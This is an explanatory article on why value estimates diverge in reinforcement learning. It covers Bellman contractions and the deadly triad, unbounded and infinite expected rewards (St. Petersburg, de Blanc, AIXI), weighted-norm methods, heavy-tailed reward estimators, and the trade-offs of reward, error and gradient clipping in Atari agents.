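# Value divergence and unbounded rewards in practical reinforcement learning systems

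## Rewards, returns and what it means for a value to diverge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving numbers, called rewards, that score the results. Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning, which does this with neural networks, to play Atari games from the screen image, control robots and fine-tune language models. Many of these systems have a component that predicts how much reward is still to come. The prediction covers many future steps, so it can be far larger than any single reward, and sometimes it grows without limit. This can happen because the available reward is unlimited, or because the learning process has failed on a problem where the correct prediction is fairly small. Both are called divergence, but they need different remedies.

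### A corridor with three squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. Three squares, s₁, s₂ and s₃, lie in a column with an exit at each end. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the agent has two actions, up and down. Leaving by the lower exit, just below s₃, earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Either exit ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go down every time.

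The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with each later reward shrunk by a further power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

An agent that starts on s₁ and goes down three times collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9², or 0.81. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, going down has a Q-value of 1 on s₃, 0.9 on s₂ and 0.81 on s₁. Going up from s₂ adds two moves, so its Q-value is 0.9³, about 0.73. Going up from s₁ leaves by the wrong exit and has a Q-value of 0.

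The choice of γ changes the problem. At γ = 0, only the final step down from s₃ has any value. At γ = 1, every action except the one that leaves by the upper exit has a Q-value of 1, so the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, which helps in understanding the larger numbers later on. Under this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.99 plans for about 100 steps.

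### How the agent learns its values

Nobody gives the agent these numbers. It can work them out because the Q-values of neighbouring states have to agree with each other. The Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state (averaged over next states, if chance plays a part). This is the Bellman equation, and Q-learning turns it into an update. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent sets

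Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and η is the learning rate. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The whole bracket, target minus current estimate, is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

Murphy runs this on the corridor with η = 1, starting from a table of zeros. In the first episode, no entry changes until the agent leaves by the lower exit, when the entry for going down from s₃ becomes 1. Each later episode extends the reward's effect one square back up the corridor, so the entry for going down from s₂ becomes 0.9 in the second episode and the entry for s₁ becomes 0.81 in the third.

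The 0.9 in the second episode came from another entry in the agent's own table, not from a reward. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. In the alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, the agent waits until the episode ends and uses the return it actually collected. This is slower and noisier, but the target contains no estimates. With bootstrapping, a mistake in the entry for s₃ passes into the entry for s₂ and from there into s₁. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on robot control, identifies this as a source of instability in large critics, because errors in next-state estimates enter the targets and repeated updates can amplify them.

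The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy from data collected by a worse one, which is called off-policy learning. This makes experience replay possible. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and trains on random batches from it, so each step can be used in many updates. The number of gradient updates per step of experience is the update-to-data ratio.

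A table works for three squares but not for screen images. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the method behind the well-known Atari results, replace the table with a neural network and adjust its weights to reduce the squared TD error. This creates a new problem because every adjustment also changes the targets. The usual remedy is a target network, a delayed copy of the network that supplies the Q-values in the target. Some implementations refresh the copy at intervals, while others update it as a slow moving average of the current weights.

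Finding the best of two actions is easy, but finding the best setting of a dozen robot joints, each of which can take any value in a range, is a search problem. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by training two networks. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the actor chooses the actions, the critic estimates their value, and the critic's TD error is used to improve the actor. From here on, "critic" means any network that estimates values, including the single network of a DQN.

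### The largest value a problem allows

Suppose that no reward is larger than r_max in absolute size. The return then cannot exceed r_max times the sum S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). No true value can therefore lie above

r_max / (1 − γ)

or below its negative. With rewards between −1 and 1 the ceiling is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. One more nine in the discount factor multiplies the possible values by ten.

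van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, used the ceiling of 100 as a test on Atari agents. They called any estimate beyond it soft divergence, because such an estimate must be wrong whatever the game. The test misses a lot, though. Reaching the ceiling takes the maximum reward at every step for ever, and as they note, the values an agent can realistically attain are usually much smaller. In the corridor the ceiling at γ = 0.9 is 10, yet the reward comes only once and the largest true value is 1. An estimate of 6 would be badly wrong and still pass.

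The ceiling is also proportional to the largest reward, r_max. In Ms. Pac-Man a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, and if that were the largest reward in the game, the ceiling at γ = 0.99 would be 160,000. At γ = 1 the formula gives no ceiling. Only a limit on episode length then bounds the return, at the maximum number of steps times r_max.

### Why exact updates settle down

For a table there is a guarantee that bootstrapping ends well. Imagine that the rewards and the odds of every transition are known, and that one sweep replaces all entries of the table with their exact Bellman targets. Suppose that before the sweep each entry is off by at most 10. The reward part of the target is exact and adds no error. The best of several numbers that are each off by at most 10 is itself off by at most 10, and averaging over next states cannot make that worse. The target then multiplies the result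 by γ. At γ = 0.9, no entry is off by more than 9 after the first sweep, or by more than 8.1 after the second. In general,

largest error after a sweep ≤ γ × largest error before it

An update with this property is a contraction. Repeating it moves any starting table towards the one correct answer, but more slowly as γ approaches 1. Halving the error bound takes 7 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

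The argument needs γ below 1 so that errors shrink. It needs bounded rewards for a less obvious reason, which Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, sets out: the classical proof measures the distance between two value functions by their largest gap, and works in a space of bounded functions where that gap is always finite. If rewards have no bound, the gap may be infinite, and 0.9 times infinity is no improvement. (Toda and others have extended the argument to some unbounded problems, which the next section takes up.)

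Real agents learn from one sampled step at a time rather than from exact sweeps. Q-learning with a table still converges if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the learning rate decays properly. In a table, each entry can change without affecting the others, but a neural network's estimates all depend on the same weights. Even if every Bellman target is closer to the truth than the old estimate was, training the network on a batch of targets also changes its estimates for other states, possibly moving them further from the truth. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that the update applied to deep networks "is not a formal contraction on the parameter space". Function approximation of this kind, bootstrapping and off-policy learning together make up the deadly triad, under which value estimates can become unbounded, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Training may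 still succeed, but the proof no longer rules out failure.

### Two meanings of divergence

In an endless row of states where every step gives a reward of 1, the true value of each state is 100 at γ = 0.99. If a table of values starts at zero and is updated with exact sweeps, its estimates rise through 1, 1.99 and 2.97 towards 100. At γ = 1, they rise through 1, 2 and 3 and grow without bound. The algorithm is working correctly, because the expected return is infinite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this possibility as the reason for discounting in tasks that have no end. A better network or optimizer will not help, so the designer has to change the objective, for instance by discounting or by scoring the agent on average reward per step.

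When γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but a network's estimate of it can still diverge. If the network's shared weights always place the estimate for the next state 2% above the estimate for the current one, and training never corrects this, each target is 1 plus 1.0098 (0.99 × 1.02) times the current estimate. Starting from zero, the estimate passes the ceiling of 100 after about 70 updates and a million after about 940. Because the estimate diverges while the rewards and true value stay small, the remedy in this case lies in the learning process.

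An infinite true value and a diverging estimate both appear in a training log as a value curve that keeps rising, but comparing the curve with the returns the agent collects helps tell them apart. If the true value is infinite, longer episodes bring ever larger returns, consistent with the critic's rising predictions, and the loss can stay small. In the undiscounted row of states, for example, the TD error is exactly 1 at every sweep. If the infinity comes from rare, enormous rewards, the average return jumps each time one arrives and never settles. If the estimate is diverging, the predicted values outgrow the collected returns and exceed the ceiling, and the loss grows with them.

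Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, logged these quantities for soft actor-critic, a common off-policy method for continuous control, with oversized critics and high update-to-data ratios. Their training script stopped a run once the critic loss exceeded 10⁸, the average size of the Q-values exceeded 10⁶, or either became non-finite. The loss limit came first in 155 of 157 stopped runs, typically with Q-values of around 10⁵. This makes sense because the loss is a squared error, which reaches 10⁸ when the critic is off by about 10,000. However, a run can recover from a spike. In the Atari runs of van Hasselt and colleagues, estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, and no run produced a non-finite number.

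A rising curve of value estimates is weak evidence of divergence, because true values also rise as the agent improves, and with γ = 0.999 correct estimates may reach several hundred. A better check compares the critic's predictions for visited states with the discounted sum of the rewards the agent went on to collect. Some gap is legitimate in off-policy learning, because the critic is estimating the value of a different policy from the one that gathered the data, but a prediction above the maximum possible return is wrong for any policy.

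### Why the size of the target matters

Large values cause problems even when they are finite and correct. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and for a squared error the gradient grows with the error. *EasyPPO* (2026) shows that for a critic whose last layer is linear, the gradient for that layer is the prediction error, V − R, times the features from the layer below. If the critic predicts 0, a target of 1,000 produces a step a thousand times as large as a target of 1.

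When the targets are a thousand times larger, proportionally larger updates to the last layer are reasonable, since its weights need to be about a thousand times larger too. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the problem is worse in the lower layers. The gradient reaches those layers through the last layer's weights, so its size depends on the error multiplied by those weights, and both scale with the target. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers, and targets a thousand times larger make those updates a million times larger, even though the features those layers compute don't need to change. In a deep network, one oversized update can move the weights into a region where the error is high everywhere.

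A smaller learning rate is a decent solution when the target size is fixed. Adam, a popular optimizer, does something similar automatically by dividing each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. But neither changes the balance between large and small errors within a batch. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one critic on many reward functions, points out that reward functions with larger scales produce larger TD errors and gradients, which can dominate what the shared critic learns.

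In reinforcement learning, the size of the targets is also hard to know in advance. The targets are sums of rewards, so they depend on the length of the task as well as the reward at each step, and they grow as the policy improves. A learning rate that works early in training, when the agent receives almost no reward, may be far too high once the agent performs well.

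## Problems whose true expected value is infinite

The ceiling of r_max / (1 − γ) holds only if no reward exceeds r_max, and some tasks have no such limit. For instance, a trading program that reinvests its profits can earn larger and larger sums for as long as it runs. Whether its return is finite depends on how fast the rewards grow.

### Growth against discounting

Suppose the first reward is 1 and each later reward is g times the one before. The reward after t steps is gᵗ, and it adds (γg)ᵗ to the return:

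G = 1 + γg + (γg)² + …

This sum equals 1/(1 − γg) if γg is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. At γ = 0.99, growth of 1% per step makes γg = 0.9999, and the return is 10,000 times the first reward. Growth of 2% makes γg = 1.0098, so every discounted reward is larger than the last and the return is infinite. The threshold is growth of about 1.01%. Rewards that grow by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage have a finite return for any γ below 1. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has a return of 1/(1 − γ)², which is also 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

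The faulty critic described earlier had the same growth factor of 1.0098, but when rewards actually grow by 2%, a critic's predictions should keep increasing.

In an example from Toda, the agent decides how fast its rewards grow. In a simple version, the agent starts with wealth w and has no other income, its savings are multiplied by R each year, and its yearly reward is the square root of what it spends. If it saves everything for T years and then spends it all, its discounted reward is (γ√R)ᵀ × √w. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, γ√R exceeds 1 when the yearly return on savings exceeds about 10.8%. At a 12% return, every extra year of waiting raises the discounted reward by about half a percent, so none of these plans is the best one and the optimal value is infinite.

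All of this assumes that the process never ends, but practical agents usually train in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, rewards that start at 1 and grow by 2% per step have a discounted return of about 1.75 million at γ = 0.99. This return is finite, but it is 17,500 times the upper limit for rewards that stay at 1, so the designer still has a serious problem of scale.

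### A single gamble with an infinite average

An expected value can be infinite without any long run of rewards. In the St. Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ. The probability of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible n contributes exactly 1 to the expected payoff:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

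An agent that learned the value of this gamble by averaging its payoffs would rarely see a dramatic change in its estimate. In N plays it can expect about N/2 payoffs of 2, N/4 payoffs of 4, and so on, up to a single payoff of about N. Each payoff size adds about 1 to the average, and there are about log₂ N sizes, so the average is around 10 after a thousand plays, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion.

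The average occasionally jumps. After a million plays, there is a 6% chance that at least one payoff was 2²⁵ or more, which would raise the average by at least 32. With a fixed learning rate, even the slow drift disappears. At η = 0.001, the estimate mostly reflects roughly the last thousand plays, so it usually stays near 10. A payoff of 2²⁰ raises it by about 1,000, and it then falls back over several thousand plays.

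The expected value is infinite only if the payoffs have no limit, and no computer can produce unlimited payoffs. The largest power of two that fits in an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number is 2¹²⁷. If the payoffs are capped there, the gamble has an expected value of 128. After a million plays the agent's average would still be near 20, so its estimate would probably be much too low. A critic trained on rewards like these would be more likely to underestimate their value than to diverge.

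Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value the logarithm of money instead of money itself. This makes the gamble worth only as much as a guaranteed payment of 4. But a gamble that pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ has an infinite expected logarithm, and any other utility function (a measure of how good an outcome is) with no upper bound also has a gamble whose expected utility is infinite. An agent with sufficiently broad beliefs has to give such gambles some probability, even if nobody offers them.

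### Beliefs that contain such a gamble

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that an ideal reasoner's prior, the probabilities it starts with, should give some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to shorter programs. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent facing an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one. Its utility depends on the output, and it gives positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations. The paper proves that, for a computable utility function, the expected utility converges if and only if the utility is bounded.

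A bounded utility has a finite expected value, but an unbounded one can have an infinite expected value. Suppose that the utility is a program's output and that every extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. A short program can print the tower 2^2^2^2, which is 65,536 when the powers are worked out from the top. Adding another 2 lengthens the program by perhaps one character, or eight bits. This divides the probability by 256 but raises the output to a number with 19,729 digits. Each further 2 increases the product of utility and probability, so the sum of these products grows without limit.

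A different prior could penalize towers more heavily, so the proof needs a sequence that outgrows every penalty a computer could calculate. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the new input. These numbers are close relatives of the Busy Beaver numbers from computability theory, and they exceed any given computable function infinitely often. (If some computable function f stayed above B from some point on, then f plus a suitable constant would exceed B everywhere. One could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs that larger function's value at p. But B(p) is at least as large as anything program p outputs, which is a contradiction.)

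De Blanc then builds a hypothesis from each record-holding program. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed, and on the new input it outputs the first number whose utility is at least as large as the record. By assumption, the hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, and each time it does, utility times probability is at least 1. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot converge.

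*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility has no upper bound, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee utility above any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If utility also has no lower bound, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee utility below any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

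Learning more doesn't help the agent. The environments in the proof reproduce everything it has seen so far, so its observations are never evidence against them. They also deliver the same perceptions whatever the agent does. The expected utility of every policy therefore contains the same unboundedly growing terms, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

De Blanc considers several ways out:

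- The utility could depend on the world instead of on perceptions. De Blanc calls the dependence on perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption philosophically, since it resembles caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. Whether the expectation converges would then depend on the utility function, and the argument might extend to some of these cases.
- The utility could be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. It has no upper bound, but only a complicated environment can produce a complicated sequence, and complicated environments have low probability.
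- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses than all computable environments.
- The utility could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest approach.

Deep RL agents don't satisfy the theorem's assumption about the prior. A critic averages targets computed from steps the agent has taken, so a possible environment with an astronomical reward doesn't affect its estimates if the agent has never received that reward. Most of these agents also have bounded utility. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no sequence of perceptions has a utility above 100, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if the agent used Solomonoff's prior.

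### An ideal agent with a general utility function

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has a prior of this kind. It chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward over all environments in a very broad class, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. No computer could run it exactly. De Blanc's result doesn't apply to the standard version because its rewards come from a finite set and its discount weights have a finite sum.

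*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function of the agent's history. It proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Discounted returns with bounded rewards meet this condition. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps changes the return by at most 0.0043. When each step has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, every continuous utility is bounded, so this generalization still relies on bounded utility, the last of de Blanc's ways to avoid divergence.

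A bounded utility does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 at every step. It receives a single reward, of 1 − 1/t, at the first step t on which it chooses action 1, and there is no discounting. First choosing action 1 at step 2 earns 0.5, at step 10 it earns 0.9, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. The agent gets nothing if it never chooses action 1, but it always earns more by waiting one more step before choosing it. Every policy therefore has a value below 1, and none is optimal. The utility is not continuous, because waiting forever is worth 0 even though the agent can still earn nearly 1 after any finite number of waiting steps.

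The example needs an endless, undiscounted process, and practical agents nearly always discount or have a time limit. At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are tied as the best time to act. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, the best time is the last step.

A general utility function must also handle hypotheses in AIXI's prior that stop making predictions at some point. One interpretation is that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where one action safely pays 1 and another pays 2 half the time and otherwise ends the process. If the reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The other interpretation is that the agent doesn't know what comes next, so it can assume the worst continuation. The resulting pessimistic expected value is always finite for bounded utilities, but it can still be infinite for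 a non-negative utility without an upper bound.

### Measuring errors relative to a growing weight

Economists often use unbounded rewards, and they have a method for solving such problems exactly when growth is slow enough. Instead of the plain largest error, which may be infinite here, the method uses a weighted supremum norm, which allows larger errors in states where values are larger. One chooses a positive weight κ(x) for each state x and measures the error in units of that weight:

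weighted error = the largest value of |error at x| / κ(x)

The contraction argument for bounded rewards then carries over with one change. If the error in each state is at most 10κ(x) before a sweep, it is at most γ × 10 × E[κ(x′)] afterwards, where x′ is the next state. If the expected weight never grows by more than a factor α in one step, that is at most γα × 10κ(x). The sweep is therefore a contraction when

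γα < 1

and the rewards themselves are no larger than some fixed multiple of κ. For rewards that grow as gᵗ, the natural weight is gᵗ, so α = g and this is the condition γg < 1 again. The contraction can be very slow. At γ = 0.99 with 1% growth, halving the error bound takes about 6,900 sweeps, compared with 69 if the rewards don't grow.

A logarithmic reward is easier to handle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the weight 1 + |log k| for a reward of log k, where k is an amount of capital. The reward divided by this weight always lies between −1 and 1. If k can at most double or halve in one step, log k changes by up to 0.69. Starting from k = 1, the weight could then rise from 1 to 1.69, which at γ = 0.99 would put γα above 1. Using the weight 100 + |log k| solves this, because it grows by at most 0.69% per step and γα is then 0.997. If capital doubled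 at every step, its discounted sum would be infinite, but the discounted sum of its logarithm would be finite because the logarithm rises by only a fixed amount each step.

Requiring growth to stay below 1/γ in every state is stricter than necessary. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, it rules out any savings problem in which the expected return on savings ever exceeds about 5%. Toda replaces it with a condition on average growth, keeping a separate error for each regime, such as boom and recession. If the two alternate, and the weight grows by 10% in a boom and shrinks by 5% in a recession, the factor γα is 1.045 in the boom and 0.9025 in the recession. One sweep can increase the largest error, but two sweeps multiply it by at most 0.943. In the savings problem with no other income, this condition is also almost necessary, because the optimal value is infinite once long-run growth outpaces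 discounting.

Limiting the growth of the value function also rules out false solutions to the Bellman equation. Take an endless row of states in which every reward is 0. Under the Bellman equation, each value is γ times the next one. The true values, all 0, satisfy it, but so do values that start at 5 and grow by a factor of 1/γ at each state. A critic with the growing values would be wrong despite having zero TD error everywhere. Ma and Stachurski (2019) point out in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below* that the Bellman equation can have several solutions in such problems, which makes the right one harder to find.

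The weighted method is generally hard to apply to such rewards. For example, an agent whose reward for spending c is −1/c never has to spend close to zero if it has enough money, but its value is below −1,000 when its wealth is only 0.001, and −∞ when its wealth is zero. The proof has to cover these states and actions too, and it is hard to find a weight that works for all of them.

*Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (Ma, Stachurski and Toda, 2021) solves many of these problems by estimating, for each state and action, only the discounted expected value of what follows. The usual Q-value also includes the immediate reward, so it can still be −∞. Suppose that the agent above receives an income of 1 or 2 each year, with equal probability. From next year on, it can spend its income as it arrives, for an average reward of −0.75 a year. At γ = 0.95, the value of its future is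 therefore between −14.25 and 0, even when its current reward is hugely negative. The transformed updates are an ordinary contraction on bounded functions, and adding the immediate reward back at the end recovers the true values. The method needs a lower bound on the expected reward at the next step, assuming the agent then acts to maximize that reward. Combined with a weight, it also covers rewards that are unbounded in both directions.

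All these theorems assume exact updates, known transition probabilities and a separate value for every state, none of which a deep agent has. For such an agent, a suitable weight can show only that the problem has a finite, unique answer.

### Finite averages with unreliable samples

Even when a reward has a finite mean, an agent can find that mean very hard to estimate from samples. Changing the St. Petersburg payoff from 2ⁿ to 1.5ⁿ makes the expected payoff 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 3, but the variance is still infinite because the squares of the payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Rawat's proof for tabular Q-learning assumes bounded rewards to limit the variance of the sampled targets.

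In *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhuang and Sui (2021) make the weaker assumption that the average of |r|^(1 + ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 the variance is finite, and smaller values allow heavier tails. The modified gamble meets this condition for any ε up to about 0.7, while the original fails it for every positive ε.

They abandon the plain average because its guarantees are weak for heavy-tailed rewards. An exploring agent needs a margin of error around each estimated reward, and it must become more certain of that margin as it makes more decisions. At ε = 0.5, cutting the permitted chance of error from 1% to 0.01% makes the margin about 21 times wider for a plain average, but only about 26% wider for some robust estimators. If an algorithm uses plain averages with valid margins, the margins eventually grow faster than the data can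 shrink them, and the agent falls back on exploring at random.

Heavy-Q-Learning, one of Zhuang and Sui's algorithms, uses a truncated mean. When the agent visits a state and action for the t-th time, the update uses the reward r only if |r| is at most

B_t = (u t / log(2SAT/δ))^(1/(1+ε))

and otherwise replaces it with zero. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and u is an upper bound on the average of |r| to the power 1 + ε. The algorithm also adds a larger exploration bonus to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Throwing away large rewards biases the estimate, so the threshold rises with the number of visits. By the time the agent accepts a very large reward, it has enough other samples to dilute it. For the 1.5ⁿ gamble, with ε = 0.5 and 2SAT/δ = 10⁸, the numbers are:

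| Visits | Threshold | Expected reward after truncation (true mean 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 335 | 2.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,200 | 2.99 |

Reward clipping, by contrast, normally uses a fixed range, so its bias never goes away. Zhuang and Sui note that its main purpose is different too, since practitioners clip rewards to stabilize network training.

Heavy tails increase the regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. With bounded rewards, the regret of good algorithms grows as √T. Heavy-Q-Learning has an extra term that grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), or T^(2/3) at ε = 0.5. Zhuang and Sui prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. In the usual theory, learning how the environment moves from state to state is harder than learning the rewards, but for ε below 1 the rewards eventually become harder to learn. As ε approaches 0, the guarantee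 becomes almost useless because the regret may grow nearly in proportion to T.

The experiments used noise with a finite mean and infinite variance. On two small artificial problems, ordinary Q-learning and a Bayesian method earned more reward at first but settled on inferior policies. The truncating algorithms explored for longer and overtook them. The researchers also tested a deep version, Heavy-DQN, on MountainCar, a simple control task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Over 24 random seeds, Heavy-DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal policy, while DQN without clipping and DQN with the best fixed clipping range, −5 to 5, got stuck on worse ones. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, since it comes from one easy task with artificial noise.

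The theorem assumes that the agent can count its visits to every state and action, but deep agents that work from screen images or sensor readings rarely see exactly the same state twice. Heavy-DQN groups similar states with a hash function and counts visits to each group, but the regret bound doesn't cover that step. The algorithm also requires the value of ε in advance. Most simulators give bounded rewards, so the variance is already finite. Heavy tails are a more realistic concern when the reward comes from market prices or network delays, or from the errors of a learned reward model.

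Truncation also has a flaw, identified in *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (Li and Sun, 2023). Its error depends on how large the rewards are, not on how much they vary. Suppose an action always gives a reward of exactly 1,000. With the setting of 10⁸ used above, Heavy-Q-Learning would replace the first 18 of these rewards with zero, although one would have been enough to learn the mean. Li and Sun instead fit the rewards with a version of the Huber loss, which is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an enormous reward has only a limited effect on the estimate. Their regret bound shrinks as the noise shrinks, but it requires finite variance. It also assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features the agent already knows, whereas a deep network has to learn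 its features.

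## Bounding the reward and the horizon

Deep RL practitioners usually keep returns finite by limiting the size of each reward or the number of steps that count. Either limit makes values smaller and easier to learn, but it can also change which policy is best.

### Clipping the reward

High scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). No single learning rate suits targets that differ this much. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced DQN, therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the error gradients and made it easier to use the same learning rate for all seven games tested. As *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint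 Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) notes, Atari scores are whole numbers, so clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 leaves only three possible values.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) kept the rule of clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 when it extended DQN to 49 games. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees that no true value exceeds 100 in any of them. In the charts for Space Invaders, the axis for the agent's average score runs up to 2,200, while the axis for its average predicted Q-value runs only up to 11. Researchers still clip rewards. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on clipped rewards and reports their unclipped scores.

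Clipping rewards therefore makes the agent maximize something other than the score researchers use to judge it. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximize how often it receives positive rewards rather than their sum.

In Bowling, for example, a throw that knocks down one pin earns the same clipped reward of 1 as a throw that knocks down all ten. Hitting one pin with each of the two balls in a frame earns 2, while a strike ends the frame after one ball and earns at most 1. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) found that agents learn to avoid strikes and spares. The paper describes an extreme case in which a run of strikes leads to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1.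 Twenty throws that hit one pin each would score only 20 points but earn a total clipped reward of 20.

Clipping can also make a good plan look bad. If a plan loses 1 point on each of three steps and then earns 100, it gains 97 points, but its clipped rewards add up to −2, and more data will not correct this. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that clipping also discourages exploration. In Kangaroo, their agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one, where the rewards may be larger.

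Clipping still performs well on Atari. Hessel and colleagues compared it with a method that adapts to the scale of the returns (described in the next section), and clipping had the higher median score over 57 games. They suggest that the frequency of rewards is a good substitute for the score in many of these games. This may not be true of tasks where a few large rewards matter most. Other tasks don't need clipping because their rewards already have a fixed range, as when a language model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

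### Clipping the error or the gradient

Reward clipping bounds the true values of the problem. Error clipping and gradient clipping keep the rewards as they are and limit how much a single sample or batch can change the network's weights.

Error clipping applies to the TD error δ, usually through the Huber loss. With a threshold of 1, the loss is

½δ² if |δ| ≤ 1, and |δ| − ½ otherwise

With error clipping, the slope of the loss is never larger than 1 in size, so an error of 1,000 has no more influence on the update than an error of 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that Double DQN, a later version of DQN, clips both rewards and errors.

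Suppose that the last action of an episode always gives a reward of 100, and that the agent learns that action's value in a table with η = 0.1. Without error clipping, the estimate rises from 0 to 99 in 44 updates. Clipping limits each increase to 0.1, so the same rise takes 990 updates, but the estimate still approaches the correct value.

Error clipping can also change the estimated value when rewards vary. An action that gives a reward of 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise has a true value of 10. Under the Huber loss, the estimate settles at about 0.11, where nine downward errors of 0.11 cancel one upward error clipped to 1. Clipping the reward instead would give 0.1, so for rare, large rewards the two methods distort the value by almost the same amount.

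Gradient clipping limits the norm of the gradient for a whole batch. If the norm exceeds a limit c, the algorithm scales the gradient down to norm c and keeps its direction. With plain gradient descent, each update then moves the weights by at most η × c, where η is the learning rate. Value estimates can still grow without limit, because many small steps in the same direction add up. A large error can also still dominate its batch, because clipping shrinks every contribution by the same factor. If one error in a batch of 32 is 1,000 and the others are about 1, the large error still largely determines the gradient's direction.

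Gradient clipping was not enough to replace reward clipping on Atari. Hessel and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on raw rewards with a gradient limit of 5 and RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales its steps much as Adam does. The agent performed far worse than it did when trained on clipped rewards.

### Discounting and time limits

A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum of bounded rewards finite but gives distant rewards almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its size.

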